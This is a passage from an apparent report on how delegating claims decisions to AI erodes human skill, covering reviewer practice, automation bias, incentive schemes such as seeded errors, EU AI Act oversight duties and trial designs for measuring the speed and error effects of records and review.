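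For autonomous decisions, the assumption is safer in one respect, because a handler cannot practise on a claim she never sees. She may still get as much practice overall if she spends the time on other claims. In the first example, where a handler delegates half her work, her output settled at 0.675 because nothing replaced the lost practice. If other claims or training replaced half of that practice, her skill would settle at 0.75 and her output at 0.86. To keep her output from falling below 1, the insurer would have to replace about 87 percent of the lost practice. That figure is optimistic, because the calculation treats the replacement as free.

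Cheaper technology could even increase learning across a whole occupation. In Afrouzi and colleagues' high-learning state, it does so by helping managers create enough new entry-level tasks. For example, an insurer might use AI to cover conditions that were previously too expensive to assess, and give those claims to its trainees.

The colonoscopy studies had mixed results, and the doctors in them still examined every patient. The models' predictions for workers who stop seeing most cases therefore rest largely on older research about disuse and on examples like the accounting firm.

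### Is losing a skill sometimes efficient?

If AI does a task reliably and better than people, an organisation may be right to let the skill go. Practice takes time that staff could spend on work the AI cannot do, and customers may get worse decisions whenever a person practises on a real case. In Caosun and Aral's model, output is *α* − *γ* when AI does everything. With *α* = 1.6 and *γ* = 0.4, output is 1.2, which is more than the 1 the worker produced at her best, even though she has no skill left. Caosun and Aral suggest data entry and standard letters as tasks of this kind.

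Suppose an insurer can keep its handlers in practice for 50,000 euros a year, and that this reduces the damage from each failure of its AI by 300,000 euros. The practice pays for itself only if the AI fails more than once every six years. If it fails once every ten years, the insurer spends 500,000 euros to save 300,000.

The firm might also find a cheaper fallback. Gan and Gan mention using a second checker or outside experts, postponing decisions, and suspending the service. A pet owner can usually wait a few days for a vet's bill to be reimbursed, so the insurer could stop processing claims until the system was back. Reviewers could also flag more cases during a failure, though somebody would then have to deal with the extra false alarms. In the simulation with the strong checker, reviewers find 21.5 percent of errors when they wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases, and 50.6 percent when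 they wrongly flag 20 percent.

This argument is persuasive for simple tasks where mistakes are soon noticed, but weaker where the insurer cannot tell how reliable its AI is. If failures came at random once every six years on average, the insurer would still have a 43 percent chance of seeing none in five years. Five years without a failure would therefore be weak evidence of whether practice was worth 50,000 euros a year.

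The AI may also fail on cases that are unfamiliar to the people who have to take over. For example, a new treatment or a change in policy wording can put claims outside what the AI can handle. If errors are more common after such changes, an organisation that plans with an average error rate will keep too little skill. Its second checker may also fail on the same claims.

The insurer also needs skilled people to establish whether its AI is reliable. If reviewers' skill declines, they find fewer errors, so the AI appears to improve and the insurer seems to have a better case for cutting their practice further.

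Outside evidence can break this circle for some errors. Customers complain about wrong refusals, though they rarely report that they were paid too much. The insurer needs people who can recognise the errors that nobody outside the firm will report. But checking a sample takes far fewer people than processing every claim, so the insurer could let most of its handlers lose the skill as long as it kept enough skilled people to check the sample.

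## Can checking AI decisions keep people skilled?

An insurer that lets most of its handlers lose the skill of assessing claims still needs a few people who can check a sample of its AI system's decisions. Checking probably keeps those people in practice if they work out each case before seeing the system's decision, and does much less if they approve finished decisions. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have mostly measured how people respond to a machine's answer, not how years of reviewing such answers affect their skill.

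### Approving a decision or working it out

Suppose the AI system refuses a claim because the dog fell ill before the policy began. The record gives the refusal, the reason and the policy clause. A reviewer can approve the refusal after checking that the reason sounds right. Or she can read the vet's notes and the policy with the refusal hidden, write down her own decision and then compare the two. The insurer can also give her some claims that the AI never handles, so that she also has to notice what is missing from the file and phone the vet.

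Someone who approves a decision skips the hardest part of the job, finding the two dates that matter, because they are already picked out in the record. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found something similar among experienced software developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

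Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models what people retain from each way of working. He defines a check as an attempt to apply the relevant rule to the evidence. A failed attempt counts, but copying a correct answer does not. In the model, each check adds one unit of strength to the person's memory of the rule, while reading an explanation without checking adds a small fraction, *ε*. If *ε* is 0.1, a reviewer who checks 10 of 80 claims and only reads the explanations for the other 70 gains 10 + 70 × 0.1 = 17 units. If she had to work out just 20 claims herself, she would gain 20.

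An insurer could force such a check by asking the reviewer a question that the AI's decision does not answer. For the refused claim, it might list four changes to the file and ask which one would reverse the refusal. To answer, she has to apply the clause herself, however much she trusts the system.

Trattner has simulated this theory but not tested it on people. The theory also assumes that people get a correct explanation from an independent source after every case, but those who review claims rarely do. *ε* may be much larger for beginners, who learn well from worked examples, so a trainee might learn a good deal from reading well-written records.

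Economic models differ on whether reviewing AI decisions counts as practice. Singh and colleagues treat deeper review as one way a firm can keep a worker engaged and so maintain her skill. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses their equation for learning and forgetting but counts as practice only cases in which a person works on the problem instead of approving the machine's output. Both positions are assumptions, so neither model shows whether review maintains skill.

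### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Experience in reviewing does not reliably protect people from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found this bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. Training and instructions did not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. The review predates current AI, but it covers both automated systems and decision aids, so it is relevant to autonomous and AI-assisted decisions.

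AI advice can strongly affect how accurate people are. Bauer cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which inexperienced readers of mammograms were right 79.7 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Trattner describes a more recent experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which correct AI advice made people about 25 percentage points more accurate and wrong advice made them about 15 points less accurate. Both experiments concern AI-assisted decisions, but a person who reviews an autonomous decision also sees the machine's answer before forming her own, so she may be just as easily swayed.

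Warnings about errors may wear off. In Trattner's model, a person's estimate of an AI system's reliability is

(*κρ*₀ + *m*)/(*κ* + *n*),

where *ρ*₀ is the reliability she has heard about, *κ* is the number of cases that this statement is worth to her, and *m* is the number of correct answers among the *n* she has seen. Suppose the insurer tells a reviewer that its AI is right 90 percent of the time, and she gives this the weight of 20 cases. After 80 correct decisions in a row, her estimate is (18 + 80)/100, or 98 percent, and she has less reason to look closely at the next claim.

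In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI system makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the candidates' mathematical ability, for which he had test scores. He randomly assigned each one a perfect AI adviser, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. They also spent less time on each application and followed the AI's recommendation more often. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

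His model shows how this can happen. A reviewer gains 1 from a correct decision. If she works out the answer herself, she is always right, but the effort reduces her gain by 0.1. When the AI is 85 percent certain, following it is worth 0.85 and working out the answer is worth 0.90, so she works it out. When the AI is 95 percent certain, following it is worth 0.95 and working out the answer is still worth 0.90, so she follows the AI and 5 percent of her decisions are wrong.

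This finding suggests that reviewers practise less as the system improves. It is a poor reason to buy worse AI, particularly where the system decides most cases alone and nobody would correct its additional errors. The recruiters with weaker AI got better during the task, but they still had the AI's advice, so this does not show that they got better at working without it.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

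One remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found, according to Trattner, that people rely less on wrong AI answers when they have to do this. A reviewer who has already recorded a decision to pay has to work out why the system refused.

But better decisions do not guarantee that people learn. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned when the AI explained the relevant facts without recommending an answer. When they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together, they learned no more than people who were told only whether they had been right. They did learn from a correct explanation given after they had answered. An insurer might therefore have a senior handler explain the right decision to reviewers, instead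 of relying on the AI's explanation of its own decision.

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two work documents with AI. For the first document, some participants, chosen at random, had to specify their goals and break down the task before the AI produced a draft. They wrote better documents than the others, both on this task and on the next, which they did without these prompts. There was also some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. But they found the work more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful, so a firm that judged such a design by staff satisfaction might drop it.

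Everyone in that experiment still had AI for the second document, so the experiment did not measure unaided performance. Writing a document is also quite different from finding an error in a decision. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study that did test people without AI. Students who had to think of ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without the model.

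For automation that acts on its own, the closest equivalent is to hand control back to the operator occasionally. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency. Handing back control helps people stay attentive, which is not the same as preserving a skill over several years.

Some organisations already use such rules. Singh and colleagues report that the oil company Shell requires staff early in their careers to frame a problem before they use AI, and that other institutions require a minimum number of cases without AI before granting access to it. These examples show that the rules are practical, but not that they preserve skill. Trattner has proposed a trial that would compare three approaches (seeing the AI's answer first, judging first and practising without AI) and later test participants on new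 cases.

### The price of attention

A reviewer's care changes the result only when the AI is wrong. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school in the US argue that keeping reviewers attentive therefore becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose an insurer pays a reviewer *R* euros for each claim that ends up correct. The AI is wrong on a share *p* of claims, and the reviewer corrects a share *e* of its errors, at a cost to her of *e*² euros' worth of effort per claim. Her expected benefit is

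*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²,

which is highest when *e* = *Rp*/2. If the insurer wants her to find 80 percent of the errors, it has to pay *R* = 1.6/*p*. That is 80 euros per claim if the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time and 800 euros if it is wrong 0.2 percent of the time, although her effort costs her only 64 cents.

Yin, Su and Li prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct results, it has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes based on accuracy may be cheaper, but for a worker who does not mind risk, their cost grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*, which rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

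The result holds only if the employer cannot observe effort or fine people for mistakes, and reviewers care only about pay and effort. In practice, reviewers also have professional pride, and the insurer can at least see whether somebody opened the vet's notes. Where the assumptions roughly hold, Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says a firm may prefer to delay better AI, accept occasional failures or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

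Yin and colleagues instead propose paying reviewers for each *seeded error* they find, meaning a known error planted among real cases as a test. If 5 percent of the reviewer's claims contain a seeded error and she earns 32 euros for each one she finds, she again chooses to find 80 percent of them. The bonus averages 0.05 × 0.8 × 32 = 1.28 euros per claim, no matter how rarely the AI itself makes mistakes.

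Seeded errors also give her more to practise on. In 80 claims she would see four seeded errors and about 1.5 real ones, instead of just 1.6 real ones. But the seeded errors have to resemble real ones, or she may learn to spot only the seeded ones. Yin and colleagues suggest creating them by altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes. If she missed a seeded error, the insurer would also have to remove it before it affected a customer.

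### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some US regulators require people to practise. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator must perform the operator's duties for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep active status. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11 percent of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of those duties under supervision before returning to normal work. To serve, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

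A record of how often people practise doesn't show how well they can do the job. A pilot can make three good landings without having to work out the aircraft's position from basic instruments, one of the tasks Casner's pilots found hard. An operator can likewise spend seven quiet shifts watching a plant that runs automatically. The reactor rules partly address this by requiring an annual operating test and yearly practice of specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

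Even measuring how often people practise a skill can be difficult. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so, and had no process to ensure that those trained to use automation remained proficient at flying manually.

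An insurer's log could easily mislead it in the same way, by showing that a reviewer approved 80 claims a day all year even if she could no longer have decided one herself. Tests have a different weakness, because someone who prepares for one may do well that week but forget much of the material by the time the AI fails. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations combine a minimum amount of unaided checking with regular tests, and give supervised practice to anyone who falls below the minimum. They acknowledge that none of their evidence isolates how a change in practice affects someone's later ability to find errors unaided.

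### How large a reserve has to be

When an automated checker fails, people need enough skill to last until new training takes effect. If the organisation needs capability *K*\* throughout, a share *q* survives each period and new training first helps after *L* periods, Gan and Gan show that it has to start with at least

*K* = *K*\*/*q*^(*L* − 1).

In one example, the required capability is 1, people lose 10 percent of their capability each period, and new training first helps after four periods. Capability must therefore start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, to still meet the requirement after three periods of loss.

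| Period of the failure | Capability if it starts at 1 | Capability if it starts at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organisation that only just meets the requirement when the checker fails falls below it one period later. Suppose reviewers must find half the errors while wrongly flagging 5 percent of sound cases. With Gan and Gan's baseline for untrained people, a team that starts at 50 percent would find about 41 percent of errors by the fourth period. To stay at 50 percent or above, it would have to start at about 60 percent. If training took eight periods to help, the starting capability would have to be 2.09 times the requirement instead of 1.372 times.

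The loss rate and the length of a period are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody improves during the failure. An insurer's reviewers would then handle claims every day and might regain their skill quickly. Trainees who are about to qualify also reduce the reserve the insurer needs.

A firm with a very good checker may choose not to keep such a reserve, because the skill adds little while the checker works. In Gan and Gan's simulation, guaranteeing 50 percent detection during any failure adds about 15 percent to the organisation's costs with the strongest checker and nothing with the two weaker ones.

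### Alternatives to a human reserve

Other arrangements can reduce the human reserve an organisation needs, or replace it entirely, if they provide protection before the next important decision.

| Alternative | When it may be enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second automated checker | It still works and uses separate evidence | Both checkers may rely on the same wrong source |
| Outside experts | They can start in time | Other firms may need them at the same moment |
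| Delaying decisions or suspending the service | Customers can safely wait | A backlog builds up |
| Flagging more cases | Someone can deal with the false alarms | More customers with sound claims have to wait |

Allowing reviewers to flag more cases can greatly reduce the skill they need to find errors. In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers need a capability of 8.31 to find 90 percent of errors without the checker if they may wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases, but 4.26 if they may wrongly flag 20 percent.

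A hospital often cannot delay decisions at all, and even at the pet insurer, suspending payments for five days would leave 5,000 claims waiting. The AI could settle them soon after it returned. If a person had to check every claim before payment, however, 13 reviewers who could take on only 40 extra claims a day between them would need 125 working days to clear the backlog.

It also matters whether anyone can undo a decision. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions, such as a financial trade, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim later, so it may need a smaller reserve than an organisation whose errors are permanent. The second checker is the only alternative in the table that allows decisions at nearly full speed, but somebody still has to be able to tell whether the checker works.

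### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and override it, and they must stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

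Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how these people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage if an automated part of the system were unavailable. A health insurer could appoint an experienced underwriter to oversee its pricing system and give her the required authority. She might then go five years without pricing a policy herself, and the Act sets no minimum amount of practice and no regular test of whether she can still do it.

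The duty to remain alert to automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias. An insurer would be more likely to meet the purpose of Article 14 by hiding the AI's answer on some cases than by only reminding reviewers that the answer might be wrong.

### Half an hour of practice a day

Suppose the insurer has people check all 1,000 daily claims before payment, and its 13 reviewers spend half an hour a day on practice. Each reviewer decides two old claims with the AI's answer hidden, then reads an explanation of the correct decision. Mistakes made in practice don't harm customers. Reviewers can't learn some skills from old files, such as how to question a vet on the phone, but Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation combined with deliberate practice can teach specific skills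 better than traditional clinical training.

The practice takes 6.5 hours a day from the team, cutting the number of claims it can check from 1,040 to 975. The backlog grows by 25 claims a day, so after 20 working days a new claim waits about half a day. The insurer could prevent this by hiring a fourteenth reviewer for 320 euros a day, which would raise capacity to 1,050 claims even with everyone practising.

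If each error found saves 300 euros, the extra reviewer pays for herself once practice helps reviewers catch slightly more than one error a day that they would otherwise miss. With 20 errors a day, practice must therefore prevent a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of errors they find. Suppose that without practice this share would fall evenly from 80 to 60 percent over four years, and that practice prevents the whole decline. The insurer then loses money on practice each day for about the first 13 months and takes just over two years to recover the total cost. A manager who has to show results this year would see a larger wage bill or slower payments, and almost no benefit.

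If one reviewer instead checks a sample of 80 claims after payment, half an hour of practice does not delay any payments. The practice costs 20 euros a day, and the reviewer checks five fewer claims each day.

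## How could the cost in speed be measured?

The delays and savings in the insurer example come from assumed figures. To replace them with measurements, the insurer would have to keep stricter records for some claims than for others, follow each claim to its final outcome, and record both the time taken and any mistakes. This is harder than timing software because the same reviewers handle many claims and the most expensive mistakes are rare.

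### The quantity to estimate

The *speed effect* of a record requirement is the change it causes in average end-to-end time and in cost per correct decision, compared with a stated alternative. The insurer has to specify both sides. It might compare a signed, hash-chained entry for every payment with the ordinary log its software already writes. The two changes are

E[*T*₁] − E[*T*₀] and E[*C*₁]/*p*₁ − E[*C*₀]/*p*₀,

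where E means an average, *T* is a claim's end-to-end time, *C* is its cost and *p* is the share of claims with a correct outcome. The subscript 1 stands for the requirement and 0 for the alternative.

Suppose the AI costs 1 euro per claim and gets 98 percent right, so each correct decision costs an average of 1.02 euros. Full review adds 4 euros per claim and raises the share to 99.6 percent, which brings the average to 5.02 euros. Each additional correct decision then costs 4/0.016 = 250 euros, which is worth paying if an error costs 300 euros. (The earlier break-even figure of 624 euros also counted delay and false alarms.) The insurer should report this additional cost as well as the average, because the average alone makes review look like a poor bargain.

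Times are just as misleading if nobody counts errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written draft. One finds and corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other skims the draft and finishes in 6. Lijo proposes reporting the time saved alongside the number of extra errors, and dividing the first by the second. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with.

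Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on AI-written company briefs, 30 percent of which contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it gave the rate as 3 percent, 22.5 percent of briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the times stated in the prompt, the reviewer did 21 minutes less checking per brief, but the errors added an average of 135 minutes per brief. Measuring only the checking time would therefore have shown a gain. No people took part, so the result is only weak evidence about human reviewers.

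### Six parts of the total

End-to-end time is the time spent deciding, recording, proving, waiting, reviewing and reworking. The table gives invented averages in working minutes per claim, counting a working day as 480 minutes. With ordinary logs, nobody checks claims before payment, 1 percent of claims lead to a dispute, and each dispute takes 20 working days. Protected records with full review halve the number of disputes, but reviewers stop 6.5 percent of claims, rightly or wrongly, and each of these takes a day to settle.

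| Part | Ordinary logs | Protected records, full review |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recording | about 0 | 0.0001 |
| Proving, in the background | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 0 | 10 |
| Reviewing | 0 | 6 |
| Reworking stopped claims | 0 | 31.2 |
| Reworking disputed claims | 96 | 48 |
| Total | 96.5 | 95.7 |

The overhead figures that developers publish, such as 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, belong in the second row. They do not help predict the total, because waiting depends on how busy the reviewers are and reworking depends on how many claims go wrong.

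Full review adds 16 minutes to a claim that nobody stops or disputes, but the mean time over all claims falls slightly because fewer are disputed. The mean doesn't show this delay, so the insurer should also report the time for a typical claim.

### A trial with four arms

| Arm | Record | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary log | None |
| 2 | Protected record | None |
| 3 | Protected record | Random 10 percent, after payment |
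| 4 | Protected record | Every claim, before payment |

All four arms use the same AI model and the same rules. Comparing arms 1 and 2 gives the effect of the protected record alone, including any time it saves in disputes. Comparing arm 2 with arm 3 gives the effect of sampled review, and comparing arm 2 with arm 4 gives the effect of full review. The AI decides autonomously in the first three arms. In arm 4 a person approves each claim, so the decisions are AI-assisted.

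The insurer also needs auditors who check a random sample of finished claims from every arm without knowing which arm each came from. Otherwise arm 4 might seem to have the most errors only because people look for them there. To show whether protected records make reviewing quicker, the trial would need a fifth arm that combines ordinary logs with review.

### Why randomising single claims misleads

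Suppose the insurer randomly assigned each claim to a trial arm. Of its 1,000 daily claims, 250 would need full review and 25 would need a sampled check. Its 13 reviewers can check 1,040 claims a day, so hardly any claims would wait, and the measured delay from full review would be about 6 minutes. If the insurer then fully reviewed every claim, the delay would be 16 minutes.

Using fewer reviewers in the trial would not solve the problem, because the arms would still share a queue. A rush of claims in arm 4 would delay the checks in arm 3, and handlers busy with reviews might take longer to answer disputes from arms 1 and 2. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) explains that ordinary comparisons can be biased when customers delay each other in this way.

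A common remedy is a switchback experiment, in which a firm switches its whole system between arms in blocks of time. Claims in different arms then no longer compete for the same reviewers, but a backlog can carry over from one block to the next. With 12 reviewers, five days of full review would leave 200 claims waiting, which would slow the next arm. The insurer could exclude data from the first day or two after each switch. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) offers tests for whether an earlier arm still affects results after a chosen period, and for whether people change their behaviour before a switch.

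Regular switching can also make an ordinary cycle look like an effect. If arm 1 always ran in the morning and arm 2 in the afternoon, arm 1 would get all the claims that had arrived over the weekend. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) examines blocks of random length as a remedy.

The insurer could instead form five teams, each with three reviewers and 200 claims a day, and randomly assign each team to an arm every morning. Three reviewers can check 240 claims a day, so they would usually clear their queue by evening. Under the earlier queueing assumptions, a claim in arm 4 would take about 14 minutes, close to the 16 minutes with one large pool. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops designs that balance the arms across several units at once, so that a busy Monday affects every arm.

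The result would still depend on staffing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) studied trials in which participants wait for help from a limited number of staff, such as patients who need a call from a support worker. In their model, enrolling more people without hiring more staff can make a trial less likely to detect a benefit, because longer waits reduce the benefit. They recommend that researchers report service levels along with results. For the insurer, that means stating how many reviewers it had and how long claims waited.

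### How many claims the trial needs

Suppose the insurer wants to detect a 5 percent change in mean time, and the standard deviation of claim times equals their mean. If claims were independent, the number needed in each arm would be

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(*σ*/*Δ*)² = 2 × 7.84 × (1/0.05)² = 6,272.

Here *σ* is the standard deviation and *Δ* is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 is for 80 percent power, meaning the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size *Δ*.

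Claims that one team handles on the same day are not independent, because they share reviewers and a queue. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, which multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the size of each group and ICC, the intra-group correlation, measures how much more alike claims in the same group are than claims in different groups. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 4.98, so each arm needs about 31,000 claims.

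| Intra-group correlation | Claims per arm | Working days for four arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,272 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 18,753 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 31,235 | 125 |
| 0.05 | 68,678 | 275 |
| 0.10 | 131,085 | 524 |

The insurer could estimate the correlation from last year's claims before committing to six months or two years. Running the trial for more days would help more than using larger groups, which would barely help. At a correlation of 0.02, a group of 200 claims gives as much information as 40 independent ones, and a group of 2,000 gives as much as 49. The insurer would also need about a third more claims if it tested three comparisons and wanted to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent.

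*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that the simple correction assumes groups of equal size. A power cut that brought in hundreds of claims would break that assumption. Because each team works in several arms, the analysis also has to allow for lasting differences between teams. In Lijo's simulation of a study of 16 workers, intervals meant to include the true effect 95 percent of the time did so only 88 percent if the analysis ignored which worker had done each task.

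Arms 1 and 2 will probably not differ clearly, and that result is informative only if the estimate is precise. With about 31,000 claims in each arm, the margin of error would be 3.5 percent either way. If the estimated difference were zero, the insurer could rule out a slowdown of 5 percent.

No trial could measure the logging delay itself. If claims took eight hours on average, detecting a delay of 8.3 milliseconds would take about 190 trillion independent claims per arm. Developers should time the software directly and use the trial to measure waiting, review and rework.

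The assumed standard deviation may also be far too low. In the example with ordinary logs, 1 percent of claims take 20 days and the rest take half a minute, so the standard deviation is almost ten times the mean. Each arm would then need about 615,000 claims even without a correction for groups, and the trial would last almost ten years. The insurer can still measure the time to the first decision within months, but for disputes it would have to accept a rough estimate based on their number and duration.

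### Rare errors need a different test

Errors are harder to measure than delays. If full review cuts the error rate from 2 to 0.4 percent, about 720 audited claims per arm would be enough to detect the difference, provided the auditors find every error. Checking 10 percent of claims after payment would cut the rate only to 1.84 percent. Detecting that difference would take about 115,000 audits per arm, which at six minutes each is more than 11,000 hours of work per arm.

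An error that affects one claim in 10,000 and costs 50,000 euros adds 5 euros to the average claim, more than the cost of a review. An arm with 31,000 claims would contain about three such errors, and the insurer could not tell whether a fall from three to one was due to review or luck. The insurer also could not easily show that such errors do not happen. According to Lijo, showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* audits without a single error, which here means 30,000.

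A quicker but narrower test uses seeded errors to measure how often reviewers notice a problem. If reviewers found 320 of 400 seeded errors, their detection rate would be 80 percent, give or take 4 points. The insurer would still have to estimate how often such errors occur in real claims.

Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89 percent of the errors in which a figure came from the wrong company, but only 44 to 67 percent of the other kinds, so its overall detection rate depended on the mix of errors. The insurer should also follow real claims for a year or more to include late complaints, though customers would still rarely report overpayments.

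### Why asking staff is not enough

A survey would be much cheaper than a trial, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,691 people in total, on short tasks such as adding numbers or finding a spelling mistake. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. They predicted their unaided times well, but expected tasks with AI to take about half as long as they actually took.

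After two tasks with AI, people were less likely to recognise that easy tasks were faster without it. In a companion experiment in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), AI reduced the effort people felt but not the time they took, so they may have mistaken less effort for less time. If so, a reviewer who finds record-keeping tedious might overestimate how much it slows her down.

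Professionals also misjudge how AI affects their speed in longer tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or banned AI for 246 programming tasks by 16 developers. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but the times they had recorded were 19 percent longer with AI. Lijo analysed the same data and found that total hours rose by 24 percent. The two figures differ because the 19 percent describes the typical proportional change, not the change in total hours.

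The slowdown itself is out of date. METR, the research organisation that ran that trial, began another in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task times by 18 percent for returning developers and 4 percent for new ones, but both results are also consistent with no change. METR considers the figures unreliable, partly because 30 to 50 percent of the developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some also found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

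METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR cites its earlier finding about misjudged time as one reason to doubt such answers.

All these studies concern AI-assisted work, and none covered records. They still give the insurer reason to measure speed with time stamps from its software instead of opinions. The insurer should also assign claims to the trial's arms itself, so that staff cannot keep difficult ones out.

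### The measurement plan for Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) sets out a plan for measuring one such system. The software, also called Mandato, checks each of an AI agent's tool calls against a signed authorisation and writes the result to a hash-chained log. It can let a call through automatically or hold it until a person confirms it, so it covers both autonomous and AI-assisted decisions. The paper describes a system under construction and reports no results.

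Racioppi's plan sets some targets in advance, so it will be clear if the system misses them. In at least 95 percent of calls that need no confirmation, the added delay should be no more than 5 percent of the median time a tool takes. The log should contain every call, even when parts of the system crash. Racioppi also plans to measure how long it takes to verify a log of a million records, how long people take to confirm a call, and how often they give up.

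Of the measurements, human confirmation matters most for end-to-end time, but it has no target. For a tool that normally takes 400 milliseconds, the delay target allows an extra 20 milliseconds. If 2 percent of calls wait an hour for a person to confirm them, the average delay is 72 seconds per call, which is 3,600 times what the target allows. Mandato could meet its speed target while the organisation using it slowed down considerably.

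The target also applies to single calls, while a claim may need many. If each call has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, 64 percent of claims with 20 calls will include at least one that does. The plan does not compare whole cases with and without Mandato, or count correct decisions, so it could measure the software's overhead but not its overall effect on speed. An organisation piloting Mandato could measure that effect by switching randomly chosen teams to it.

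### What legal deadlines could reveal

Without a trial, researchers might learn something from laws that take effect at different times. The EU AI Act's logging duties start in December 2027 for uses such as health insurance pricing, eight months before they start for products such as medical devices. During those months, the products could serve as a comparison group for the uses already covered.

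Suppose the average decision time rises from 40 hours before December 2027 to 46 hours afterwards in the first group, and from 30 to 33 hours in the second. The estimated effect is (46 − 40) − (33 − 30) = 3 hours. This estimate is correct only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful for businesses as different as insurance and medical devices. Comparing similar insurers inside and outside the EU might be more convincing.

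Firms will also prepare early, and some may have prepared for the original deadline before the EU postponed it. If the insurers had introduced their logs by the summer of 2027 and these had already added 2 of the 3 hours, the "before" figure would be 42 hours and the estimated effect only 1 hour. If the medical device makers also started early, comparing the insurers with them would shrink the estimate further.

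Firms can also choose whether the duty applies to them. An insurer might stop using AI for pricing or redesign its product to fall outside the high-risk category, as some US companies stayed below the size limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If the firms with the most expensive records leave, a study of only those that remain will understate the duty's cost. Researchers should therefore keep tracking firms that leave, and find out when each firm actually changed its software.

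Even then, the estimate would not isolate the effect of protected records, which the Act does not require. Other duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, start on the same dates, so a slowdown after December 2027 could come from the logs, the people now checking decisions, or both. The insurer's four-arm trial could separate these effects because it introduces protected records with and without review.

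## How could the loss of expertise be measured?

An insurer can measure the speed of its claims process from time stamps, but no software records how well a handler could decide claims without the AI system. To measure that, someone has to test her without it. They also have to test comparable colleagues who kept deciding claims themselves, because her skills might have changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

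### The skill effect

The *skill effect* of delegation is the difference in later unaided performance between people whose work an organisation gave to AI and comparable people who kept doing it. In symbols, it is

*λ* = E[*Y*₁] − E[*Y*₀],

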